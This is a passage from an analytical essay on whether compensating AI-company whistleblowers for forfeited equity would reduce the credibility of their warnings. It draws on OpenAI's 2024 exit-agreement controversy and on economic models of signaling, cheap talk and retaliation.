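# Would Compensating AI Lab Whistleblowers Reduce the Credibility of Their Warnings?

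## What do AI staff risk losing when they speak out?

An AI whistleblower is a current or former employee of an AI company who warns regulators, journalists or the public about danger or wrongdoing at the company. Whistleblowers often have a lot of money at stake, because AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which can be shares, options or units that entitle them to some of the profits. Some people have proposed that donors or governments repay whatever a whistleblower forfeits. Repayment might encourage more insiders to speak out, but it might also remove the sacrifice that leads others to believe them.

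The best-known case is that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years there, much of it spent forecasting AI progress. He told his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". According to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald also ran, he could keep the equity he had already earned if he signed OpenAI's standard exit papers, which included a promise not to speak ill of the company. He refused so that he could criticise OpenAI freely, and risked losing equity worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned.

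### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

The obligation began with the grant agreement under which staff received their equity, long before anyone resigned. Section 4 required departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested units, meaning equity they had already earned and would normally keep on leaving. When someone resigned, OpenAI (2024) sent a letter repeating the deadline, along with a contract called a General Release.

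OpenAI offered only the vested equity itself in return for a signature. Clawbacks, contract terms that let a company cancel or take back vested equity, are not normal practice even in Silicon Valley. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

By signing, the employee gave up every claim against OpenAI that can legally be waived, including claims over whistleblowing. The employee also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party that were reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date. Such a non-disparagement agreement restricts more than ordinary confidentiality does, because a person who keeps every company secret can still break it by criticising the company using public facts.

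Another paragraph required the employee to keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover damages, legal fees and the equity. An arbitrator, not a jury, would hear the dispute.

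People who signed the papers could still give information to state or federal agencies and take part in their investigations, but they waived any money an agency might recover on their behalf. The heaviest penalty was for speaking to the public.

Some departing employees had little time to think about any of this. Piper's second report, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* excerpts, describes two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. Nearly everyone seems to have signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong that Adam Scholl co-wrote, estimates that more than 500 people may have done so. Because signers could not mention the agreement, outsiders could easily take their silence as a sign that they had no serious criticism to make.

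### What OpenAI withdrew, and what Kokotajlo kept

Kokotajlo made his refusal public in a LessWrong comment on 11 May 2024. Vox published its investigation on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The next day, the case study reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

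A few days later, OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and release former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Altman said he had not known about the cancellation provision. Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023, with his signature, for the company that handles OpenAI's equity.

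Kokotajlo risked a loss that he did not in the end suffer, and in May 2024 he confirmed that he still had the equity. Accounts of the case often blur this, and AIWI, for example, describes the equity as "forfeited". The dates suggest otherwise, since 60 days from any day in April end no earlier than 31 May, and OpenAI had reversed itself by then. But he did refuse in April, when he had every reason to expect the loss, and he lived with that expectation for several weeks. Listeners judging his sincerity should consider what he expected when he decided. Donors should also consider the outcome, because repaying him in full in early May would have replaced money that he turned out to keep.

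Kokotajlo wrote in a LessWrong thread, started by the user simeon_c, that the equity was hard to value but "probably would have been about 85%" of his family's net worth at least. He confirmed to another user that the family would have kept $15 for every $85 it gave up. If the equity was worth the reported $1.7 million, that would have left them about $300,000. Other press estimates of the equity are a little higher, with TIME giving approximately $2 million.

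The reversal was also incomplete. When Scholl's post appeared, only five former employees had publicly reported being released. One of the five explained in the comments that the release allowed him to criticise OpenAI but apparently did not lift the secrecy clause, so he had asked the company's permission before mentioning it. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, received an informal email and thought its legal status was unclear, because the contract required any changes to be in writing and signed by both sides. Kokotajlo still had to honour the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

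Other companies' promises vary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had used similar non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and began removing them in June 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety. According to AIWI, the institute's January 2026 index gave full marks only to Anthropic for stating that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, while Meta, xAI and DeepSeek scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. These commitments are mostly voluntary, and legislators in Washington and several states have only begun to back them with law.

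### How equity ties people to a company

Staff earn equity over time, and those who leave for any reason lose the portion that has not vested. This puts a price on quitting, whereas the OpenAI clawback put one on speaking out. But speaking out can also cost staff their unvested equity, because an employer who dismisses a critic ends the vesting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has said that the company did so shortly before close to $1 million of his equity was due to vest, and offered him the equity if he would sign the exit papers. He too declined to sign.

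The wait for a first portion of equity has become much shorter since then. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), the industry standard was 12 months; OpenAI cut its wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the wait altogether. A new recruit at OpenAI can therefore leave early and keep some equity. At Anthropic the wait was still six months when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could end humanity. He had been there four months and left before any of his equity vested. He pointed to this himself, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

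Coxon's remark is about having no stake, which is a different reason to believe someone than their having made a sacrifice. He gave up equity by leaving two months before he would have earned it, which also left him with no financial interest in Anthropic's success. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's rival. A listener might count that against him, although his warning covered the whole industry and a general loss of confidence in AI would presumably hurt OpenAI too.

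Many OpenAI staff in 2024 received more of their pay in units than in salary. The best indication of what such holdings can be worth comes from tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell shares to approved investors. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported the plan for one such sale, which closed that October at about $6.6 billion. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), published by Augment, a firm that deals in private shares, puts the number of sellers at more than 600, of whom about 75 reached a cap of $30 million each. The average was roughly $11 million per seller, and around $8 million for those below the cap. These people had enough vested equity to be worth selling, so the averages are a poor guide to what a recent hire might lose. But they are far higher than Kokotajlo's $1.7 million, and they give a sense of what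 it would cost to compensate a senior researcher for such losses today.

A private company can control employees' equity without taking any back, because it decides who may sell and when. OpenAI used to exercise that control unevenly. In the three rounds of share sales it had held by June 2024, former employees typically sold months after current ones, according to a CNBC report on Newsio (2024). Its documents also let it buy out a holder at "fair market value" whenever it chose. OpenAI gave up that power the same month and stopped excluding former staff who had joined competitors from sales, according to a later CNBC report on Newsio (2024). The tender offer of late 2024 took place under the looser rules, at $210 a share, as Fortune (2024) reported.

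Staff with equal access to share sales still depend on the company. Barnes recalled only intermittent chances to sell, and said OpenAI had not let her donate the equity or give it to a colleague. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just founded a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up vested equity was "this huge proportion of my net worth" and that he worried about what would happen to it. Even if exit papers were reformed, someone in Ho's position would have a reason for caution, because his own equity would lose value if he gave a warning and investors believed it.

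Selling shares first solves that problem, and Barnes did so to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. At OpenAI, staff's ability to sell still depended on the company for much of 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, but CTech said a further tender offer might be a sign that the company was in no hurry to go public.

Staff are freer to speak out if their company is listed on a stock market. Once any lock-up has ended (the period after a listing in which insiders agree not to sell), they can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer, and the company can no longer exclude critics from the sale. However, unvested equity still lapses when they leave, and insider-trading law restricts selling on the basis of undisclosed facts that would move the price. An employee who has discovered a serious danger may therefore have to warn first and sell afterwards,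 at whatever the shares are then worth. The public price makes the loss easy to measure, which would help anyone who wants to repay it.

Money may not be the main restraint in any case. Barnes wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that it had not occurred to her that OpenAI could claw back her equity. She thought three other pressures did more to hold back criticism of AI labs:

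- confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person observed inside;
- the labs' informal power, from cooler research collaboration to making life harder for a critic's colleagues;
- the wish of many researchers to remain neutral experts and not become advocates.

This is one person's recollection, and she had signed. But it is a reason to doubt that equity alone explains the silence of 500 people, or that repaying equity would be enough to end it.

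### The proposal to repay Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo gave his 85% estimate in a thread that began as a request for money on his behalf. simeon_c called his refusal a public service and asked whether funders of AI safety work could offer "some money or social reward" for it. simeon_c thought that repaying everything would probably be too much for them, but that some money would reward the act and encourage future safety staff to refuse too. The thread also contains a tentative offer to raise a substantial fraction of the loss. Kokotajlo thanked people for their support and said his family was doing fine.

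One participant asked whether the sacrifice had been worth it even in altruistic terms, since Kokotajlo might have donated the money. The same comment also gave a reason to compensate people: those who face the choice next might be less willing to bear such a loss, and it would be good if they could keep their freedom to speak too. Compensation matters most for this group, because people who would refuse to sign at any price would do so without it. Much of the dispute over compensation is about whether warnings from people who need it to speak out deserve less belief.

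Another commenter thought refusing to sign was clearly worthwhile, arguing that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leading post in AI safety. If many employers in the field agreed, the career benefit of refusing would offset some of the financial loss. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI for a month objected that non-disclosure agreements are standard and often harmless, and that the real problem is secret non-disparagement agreements.

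The most substantial challenge came from a commenter who suggested funding legal action against OpenAI instead. The commenter argued that a court would probably not uphold the clawback, and that a precedent would protect every former employee at once. The possibility that strangers might raise part of the money would reassure far fewer people, and some would never hear of it. Compensation would also financially reward OpenAI for bad behaviour, since the company would keep the equity while donors covered the loss. The commenter conceded that lawsuits are expensive, but pointed out that the equity at stake was also worth a lot. A participant who had favoured compensation replied that a legal defence was a marginally better use of funds, and that both were probably worth paying for.

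Events soon confirmed half of this argument. Removing the threat protected everyone at once, at far lower cost than repaying hundreds of people. But press coverage got the threat removed within days, without a court ruling, so there is no precedent to bind OpenAI or any other company. A lawsuit over vested equity also could not have helped with unvested equity, a fall in the share price or the informal pressures that Barnes described.

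### Indemnity, reward and legal protection

The thread did not distinguish between several remedies. An indemnity is a payment that restores some or all of what a person lost by speaking out. A reward is a payment that can leave the person better off than if they had stayed silent. Legal protection prevents the loss or holds the employer responsible for it, for instance by voiding a clawback or outlawing retaliation. simeon_c spoke of rewarding Kokotajlo, but paying him a fraction of his lost equity would have been a partial indemnity.

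A person's net loss from speaking out is everything they lose in money, career and relationships, minus any compensation. Suppose Kokotajlo had lost the whole $1.7 million in equity and donors had repaid half. He would have been left $850,000 out of pocket, besides any harm his refusal did to his career and friendships. If donors had repaid all of it, he would have had no financial loss, but the other losses would have remained. Repaying someone's lost equity in full therefore seldom makes up for everything they lose by speaking out.

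People also use "credibility" to mean two things, and compensation may affect each differently. Informational value is how much a warning should change a rational listener's belief that the danger is real. Perceived credibility is how much actual listeners believe the warning. AIWI quotes a LessWrong user who observed that the 85% figure went viral and made Kokotajlo "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter". Anyone who still thinks he lost the money is giving him credit for a loss that never happened, though he was willing to bear it.

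Payment can make a warning seem more or less credible than it is. If a donor secretly promises in advance to cover an employee's losses, the audience sees the same apparent sacrifice, but the employee risks less by speaking, so the warning is weaker evidence of what they believe. An unexpected gift from a donor a year after the warning leaves that evidence intact, because the employee risked as much as they appeared to, but a hostile newspaper can now describe them as paid.

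## What does a sacrifice tell a listener, and what does compensation take away?

To judge how much to believe a warning, a listener has to consider who else would have given it. The warning is strong evidence if only people who had seen a danger would have spoken, but no evidence if colleagues with nothing to report would have spoken just as readily, even if this speaker is honest. A sacrifice matters because it can deter people who have nothing to report. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and witnesses to crime, and their models show fairly clearly when repaying a loss would weaken a warning and when it would make no difference.

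### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much such a message can convey. An informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both, and the two want somewhat different actions. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will report only a broad range in which the truth lies. The closer their preferences are, the more the receiver can learn.

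Suppose a danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and a regulator wants to match its response to the danger exactly. An insider is more cautious and always wants a response 10 points stronger. If the regulator took exact numbers at face value, the insider would add 10 to each one. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the insider would add more, and the numbers would lose their meaning. In the standard version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred response, the insider can credibly say only "below 30" or "above 30". The regulator responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 15 or 65. If the danger is exactly 30, the insider wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the insider gains nothing by lying when the danger is lower or higher than 30.

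If the insider wanted a response only 5 points stronger, they could credibly report one of three ranges. If they wanted one at least 25 points stronger, the regulator could learn nothing from a warning that involved no sacrifice.

So a whistleblower who has given up nothing can still be worth believing if their aims are close to the listener's. Compensation should therefore matter less to a listener who already shares the whistleblower's attitude to risk than to a regulator or investor who suspects AI safety researchers of exaggerating.

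### When a loss is informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks how an employer can tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. In its main example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education does not change what anyone is worth, but y units of it cost the more productive workers y/2 and the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

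A less productive worker will not study if 1 is more than 2 − y*, and a productive worker will study if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell the two groups apart perfectly. This separating condition applies to any costly signal. People with the claimed quality must be willing to send it, and people without that quality must be unwilling. For whistleblowers, the claimed quality is sincere concern.

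In Spence's model, an education requirement of 1.1 sorts applicants just as well as one of 1.9. The higher requirement only makes the productive workers study more, because the others do not study in either case. If whistleblowing works in a similar way, some of what a whistleblower loses may give listeners no extra information, and donors could repay that part without weakening the warning.

Spence also noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability and unrelated to another. This is why a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity and not of accuracy. People who are convinced of a danger will give up more to speak about it than people who are not, but a convinced researcher who has misread a test result may give up just as much as one who has read it correctly.

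Education in Spence's example costs some people more than others. Forfeiting equity costs two people with the same holding the same sum, whatever they have seen. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) covers a closer case. It extends Sobel and Crawford's model by letting the sender burn money, which means taking a pure loss to back up a message. An equal cost can still be informative, because some people care more than others about being believed. *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) corrected several errors in the original analysis but confirmed that burning money can in principle reveal everything the sender knows. In the regulator's case, the insider would burn more money the greater the danger.

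Kartik also showed that when the sender can burn only a little money, the outcome is close to that of cheap talk alone. A whistleblower whom donors repaid in full would be close to that case, unless they had also lost something else by speaking out. Kartik also proved that, except in rare borderline cases, burning money can make words credible only if cheap talk could have been credible without it. If two former employees have given up the same amount and describe different dangers, their sacrifices show that both care a good deal but don't help listeners choose between their accounts.

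The comparison with whistleblowing is imperfect because senders in these models choose how much to give up. OpenAI had set a single penalty for criticism of any kind, so an employee leaving in early 2024 could not give up a tenth of their equity to express mild concern and all of it to express alarm.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI company has 200 staff, and 40 of them have seen a real danger. The most that each of these 40 would give up to speak out ranges evenly from nothing to $4 million. The other 160 have seen no danger. Some of them would still like to give a warning, perhaps because they have a grudge or enjoy attention, and the most they would give up to do so ranges evenly from nothing to $1 million. Anyone who speaks out forfeits $2 million of equity and suffers $0.5 million of harm to their career.

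Each person speaks if they value speaking more than its net cost, after any compensation. Without compensation, the net cost is $2.5 million. Of the 40 people who have seen the danger, 15 would pay that much, and nobody without a real concern would. If donors repay half of the equity, the net cost falls to $1.5 million and 25 people speak. Nobody without a real concern would pay $1.5 million either, so every warning is still real, and a rational listener who knows about the payment should believe these 25 people as firmly as the original 15.

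Full repayment, by contrast, leaves only the career harm, which half of the people who have seen no danger are willing to bear. Listeners now hear 35 real warnings and 80 unfounded ones.

| Share of equity repaid | Net cost of speaking | Real warnings | Unfounded warnings | Share of warnings that are real | Chance that a silent person has seen danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5m | 15 | 0 | 100% | 13.5% |
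| Half | $1.5m | 25 | 0 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Three quarters | $1.0m | 30 | 0 | 100% | 5.9% |
| Nine tenths | $0.7m | 33 | 48 | 41% | 5.9% |
| All | $0.5m | 35 | 80 | 30% | 5.9% |

Credibility therefore falls suddenly. Donors can repay three quarters of the equity without attracting any unfounded warnings, because the net cost is still at least $1 million, the most that anyone without a real concern would pay. Repaying the last $500,000 adds warnings from five more people who have seen the danger and 80 who have not. A fully compensated warning is still some evidence, since it raises the chance that a randomly chosen member of staff has seen the danger from 20% to 30%. With no compensation, or with half of the equity repaid, a warning raises that chance to 100%.

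Compensation also changes what listeners can conclude from silence. With no compensation, 185 people stay silent, and 25 of them (13.5%) have seen the danger. Repaying half the equity reduces this to 15 out of 175 (8.6%), and repaying all of it reduces it to 5 out of 85 (5.9%). Silence becomes more reassuring because fewer people are keeping quiet for fear of the loss. This would have considerably helped outsiders interpret the silence of several hundred former OpenAI staff. In this example, though, listeners get the full benefit once donors have repaid three quarters of the equity. Beyond that point, further payments lead equal proportions of the silent people who have seen the danger and those who haven't to speak, so the share of silent people who have seen it stays at 5.9%.

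The value of the extra real warnings depends on how many people know about the danger. If all 40 have seen the same danger, the 15 who would speak without compensation may be enough to alert the public. If only one of them has seen it, the chance that the public hears of it is 37.5% without compensation, 62.5% with half the equity repaid and 87.5% with all of it repaid.

These calculations assume that listeners know what the donors have paid. If donors secretly repaid everything, listeners would believe all 115 warnings and be wrong about 80 of them. Listeners who wrongly suspected full repayment would give 15 people with real concerns only a 30% chance of being right.

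### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the career harm is $1 million instead of $0.5 million. Full repayment of the equity then leaves a net cost of $1 million, which is enough to deter everyone without a real concern. Thirty people speak, all with real concerns, whereas only ten would have spoken without compensation. So repaying someone's equity in full need not reduce their credibility, as long as they have lost enough in other ways.

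If Beth Barnes was right that other pressures do more than equity to hold back criticism, donors could repay equity without making warnings much less credible, although this would also bring forward fewer new whistleblowers than if equity were the main barrier. But these other losses vary widely between people. An employee who has already been dismissed, or who is leaving the industry anyway, may have few career prospects at AI labs left to lose. Repaying all of that person's equity could reduce their net loss to almost nothing, and a listener would have to rely on other evidence to judge the warning.

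Now suppose that both groups value speaking out equally, at anything from nothing to $4 million. Without compensation, 15 people who have seen the danger speak, and so do 60 who have not. With full repayment, the numbers are 35 and 140. In both cases 20% of the warnings are real, which is also the share of all staff who have seen the danger. The sacrifice never helped listeners judge whether a warning was real, so repaying it does not make the warnings less credible. Spence described the same result for any signal whose cost is unrelated to the quality it is supposed to show. People with and without the quality behave alike, so observers cannot use the signal to tell them apart.

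The original example groups honest mistakes with grudges, but they need to be considered separately. Suppose eight of the 160 people who have seen no danger sincerely believe that they have, and value speaking as highly as the 40 who are right. Without compensation, 15 people give real warnings and three give mistaken ones. With half the equity repaid, 25 give real warnings and five give mistaken ones. The share of warnings that are real is 83% either way. Any loss of equity, however large, would deter the same proportion of mistaken believers as of people who are right.

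The effect of compensation therefore depends largely on how much people without a real concern would give up to speak. If they would give up very little, as in the original example, most of a whistleblower's loss isn't needed to deter them, and donors can repay that part. If they would give up nearly as much as people with a real concern, the loss did little to screen them out even before compensation. Compensation does the most harm between these extremes, where the full loss deters them but the loss that remains after compensation would not.

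### What silence means when employers can retaliate

The career harm in the worked example is a fixed sum, but a real employer can choose how severely to retaliate and can threaten to do so in advance. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) examines what an authority can learn from unverifiable reports under these conditions. In a company version of the paper's model, an executive may break the rules, an employee can see whether this has happened, and a regulator decides whether to investigate. The executive never sees the employee's report, but does see whether an investigation begins and can threaten to punish the employee if one does.

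If a regulator investigates only after a complaint, any investigation proves that the employee has complained. The executive can therefore threaten a ruinous punishment and never have to carry it out, because the employee stays silent. The regulator then cannot tell whether there was anything to report.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making investigations less revealing. The regulator should investigate some executives nobody has reported, and may have to leave alone some who have been reported. An employee can then plausibly deny having caused an investigation, and an executive who wants to deter complaints has to punish even employees who have said nothing, which is a burden on the executive. With the payoffs in the paper's main illustration, the best policy is to investigate half of the executives whom employees report and about 5% of the rest. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation,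 and Whistleblowing* (2019), keeps the central conclusion that authorities who respond too readily to reports will stop receiving them.

A change in British accounting regulation suggests how large the effect might be. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only when someone credible complained. It then began routinely checking a significant number of firms every year. Complaints rose from an average of four a year between 1999 and 2004 to about 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that auditors felt safer complaining once clients could no longer assume that an investigation meant their auditor had complained. They call this an anecdote and accept other explanations. If they are right, the change made speaking up much safer without paying anyone.

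Their model also shows that a regulator can learn little by counting complaints, because under any single policy a given number of complaints is consistent with any amount of wrongdoing, from none to universal. Even a change in the number can mislead, because some employees may gain from an investigation of an innocent executive. In one of their examples, a new policy reduces the complaint rate from 70% to 30% while wrongdoing rises from zero to 30%. They warn that measures to protect whistleblowers "may end up empowering scoundrels".

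The regulator can still learn from an experiment that raises both rates of investigation in the same proportion, because an investigation then reveals no more about who complained than it did before. Employees' reports therefore change only if executives' behaviour changes. If the regulator doubles both rates and the share of executives facing complaints falls from 30% to 10%, wrongdoing must have fallen by at least 20 percentage points.

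If whistleblower warnings from AI companies doubled after a compensation fund opened, donors could not tell from the number alone whether the fund had uncovered hidden dangers or encouraged false alarms. They would have to find out whether the warnings were true.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel set cash awards aside as a separate subject, but an indemnity could fit into their analysis. A promise to cover whatever the employer takes away would weaken the employer's threat, since a given punishment would do less to deter employees from speaking. An indemnity would add the most for a former employee who criticises a company in public under their own name, because they can't use the deniability that helps someone reporting in confidence to a regulator. It would also leave donors exposed, because the employer would decide how large a loss they had to cover.

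### When there is more than one potential accuser

Whether someone speaks may also depend on whether they expect a colleague to support them. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a manager who may commit offences, witnesses who may accuse the manager truthfully or falsely, and a judge who must rely on the witnesses' word alone. Witnesses want a guilty manager convicted. They may also resent or like the manager, and they suffer retaliation if an accusation fails.

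With a single witness, some risk of retaliation makes accusations more believable. Suppose that grudges follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that having seen an offence adds one standard deviation to a person's wish for a conviction. If a failed accusation brings no retaliation, 84% of people who have seen an offence will make an accusation, but so will 50% of people who have not. If the two groups are the same size, an accusation is then only 1.7 times as likely to come from someone who has seen an offence as from someone who has not. Suppose instead that a failed accusation brings retaliation that matters as much to the accuser as one standard deviation, and that one accusation in three succeeds. The figures drop to 16% and 2%, which removes most of the true accusations and nearly all of the false ones, and the ratio rises to about seven.

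Pei and Strulovici found that even a slight loss to the accuser can make accusations highly informative if the punishment for the accused manager is severe. In their model, severe punishment goes with a low chance of conviction, so an accuser should expect retaliation and has very little chance of success. Only someone who cares a great deal will make an accusation under those conditions. Much the same might be true of a warning about AI that will probably change nothing. A modest loss may then be enough to deter people with weak motives, in which case donors could repay most of a large loss.

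The result depends on extreme grudges being rare, as they are in a normal distribution. If a company had a few enemies who would endure almost anything to hurt it, retaliation would silence honest witnesses but not those enemies.

With two potential witnesses, the risk of retaliation can have the opposite effect. Suppose the judge convicts if it is sufficiently likely that the manager has committed at least one offence. Pei and Strulovici show that when the punishment is severe, a conviction requires two accusations. The manager can therefore avoid conviction most of the time by never committing more than one offence. Someone who has seen that offence knows that their colleague has probably seen nothing, and expects to face retaliation alone. Someone who has seen nothing has more reason to expect a colleague to make an accusation. This discourages honest witnesses and encourages false accusers,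 until the accusations carry almost no information.

Compensation can fix this. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, an earlier version of the work, Pei and Strulovici (2019) propose compensating anyone who turns out to be the only accuser for exactly their losses from retaliation. This indemnity makes accusations more credible because honest witnesses no longer have to fear being alone, while false accusers still face some risk. If both witnesses accuse the manager and the judge acquits, both suffer retaliation and neither receives anything.

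Pei and Strulovici acknowledge two drawbacks of compensation. Someone outside the dispute has to fund it, and the amount rises with the severity of the retaliation. The manager and both witnesses could also collude by agreeing that one witness will make an accusation, the manager will not retaliate, and all three will share the payment. A self-funding scheme would not need outside money, but it would have to take money from people who stayed silent when a colleague spoke up. That would give them a reason to join in accusations whether or not they had seen anything.

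Whether compensation helps or harms therefore depends partly on what colleagues have seen. According to Pei and Strulovici, the threat of retaliation makes accusations more informative if witnesses tend to have seen offences together, and less informative if one person seeing an offence makes it less likely that another has. Many employees might notice a flaw in a widely used AI model. Someone who reports a real flaw can then expect support from colleagues, unlike someone who invents one, so a willingness to sacrifice helps distinguish true warnings from false ones, and compensation could weaken that signal. An incident that managers have confined to a small team is closer to the opposite case, where an honest witness feels isolated and compensation is most likely to help. The analogy is loose, because the isolation in Pei and Strulovici's model comes from a manager who deliberately limits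 the number of offences.

The standard listeners set also affects what they hear. In a further revision of the paper, Pei and Strulovici (2021) compared a rule that requires two accusers with one under which each accusation adds equally to the chance of conviction. Requiring two accusers made each less credible. Journalists and regulators who will not take an AI whistleblower seriously until a second one appears may be making the same mistake, since an honest insider who expects this has less reason to go first.

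Removing the accusers' risk altogether is also unsafe. One option is to keep reports secret until two people have accused the same person, so that nobody faces retaliation alone. Pei and Strulovici object that people could then make accusations with impunity, which "replaces false negatives with false positives".

### Warnings that listeners can check

In all these models, listeners have to take the speaker's word. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, another paper by Kartik, contrasts cheap talk with a line of research that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, where people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Disclosing documents or test results is close to this second case. Vox could show that Sam Altman's signature was on OpenAI's incorporation papers, and nobody had to know what Vox's sources had given up, or whether anyone had paid them, to believe it.

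Checking can replace much of the filtering that a sacrifice would otherwise do. In the worked example, staff give 115 warnings when donors repay them for all their equity. If an investigator could confirm every real warning and catch nine out of ten unfounded ones, 35 real warnings and eight unfounded ones would remain, raising the share that are real from 30% to 81%. However, this would take more of the investigator's time, with 115 claims to examine instead of 15.

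Motive still matters a little even when the evidence is genuine, because a source chooses which documents to hand over and might leave out the memo that explains an alarming test result. A listener who knows that the source had something to gain should look harder for what is missing. But this is a narrower problem than deciding whether to believe the source, and the company can often solve it by publishing the rest of the record.

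Judgements and forecasts are much harder to check. When Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, no document could have settled whether he was right. Listeners had to consider whether he meant it, and his willingness to lose most of his family's wealth was good evidence that he did. But sincerity is least sufficient in forecasting, because an honest and well-informed person can easily be wrong about the future. To judge whether a forecast is likely to be right, listeners would do better to look at the forecaster's reasoning and past record, which do not depend on whether anyone has paid the forecaster.

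Many warnings combine a factual claim that can be checked with a prediction that is harder to judge. A researcher might say that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, and that this recklessness will end in disaster. An investigator can establish whether the company ran the test, so compensating the researcher does little to weaken that part of the warning. But a listener who cannot independently judge the prediction of disaster has good reason to ask what the researcher stood to lose by making it.

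## What happens to reporting when speaking out costs less?

In the worked example, compensation did harm only if people with no real concern would speak up once they had less to lose. How many would is an empirical question. Researchers have studied related choices in company fraud, workplace safety and laboratory games, where the loss from speaking up varied and nobody offered a reward. None of these studies involved AI staff, but in most of them people reported more when they had less to lose. Claim quality, the share of reports that prove true, sometimes fell sharply, depending on who gained from a false report and whether anyone checked it.

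### Staff who profit from silence

Equity can keep employees quiet even if nobody threatens to take it away. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises. Companies that misreport their finances usually do so to push that price up. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether such companies give ordinary staff more options. They used 784 shareholder actions involving 663 companies, according to the finance magazine CFO.

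While the misreporting lasted, these companies granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. Fortune (2017) reported that the rate of option grants fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped. Misreporting companies that no employee exposed had granted options on 2.44% of their shares, 78% more than the 1.37% at those that an employee did expose.

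Call and his co-authors concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff stock options. Sloan (2016), in a response in the same journal, called the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Companies that grant many options may differ from others in ways that also affect whistleblowing, such as being younger or having more loyal staff. The study also cannot show whether options discourage false claims as well as true ones, because every company in the sample had faced allegations of misreporting.

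Equity could in principle encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes the argument that long-term shareholders should want to stop a fraud before it grows. But it also cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that unrestricted stock, which the holder is free to sell, made people less willing to report. People who can sell soon may need the fraud to stay hidden only until they do, whereas those who must hold their stock for years are more likely to still own it when the truth comes out. AI staff who can sell only at occasional tender offers are somewhere in between, and a stock market listing would bring them closer to being able to sell freely.

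Managers' incentives may matter too. *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022) found that accounting employees' incentives were more strongly related to misreporting where senior executives had stronger contractual incentives to misreport.

For AI staff, these findings apply more to the equity people keep than to the equity they forfeit. A fund that repaid only cancelled or unvested equity would not help an employee who still owns vested shares and fears that a warning would lower their value.

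### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

Unemployment insurance is the closest thing to a partial indemnity outside the laboratory. It replaces some of a dismissed worker's wages for a limited time, and pays no extra to people who have reported their employer. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in these benefits, which make losing a job less costly. They found that after the increases, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties.

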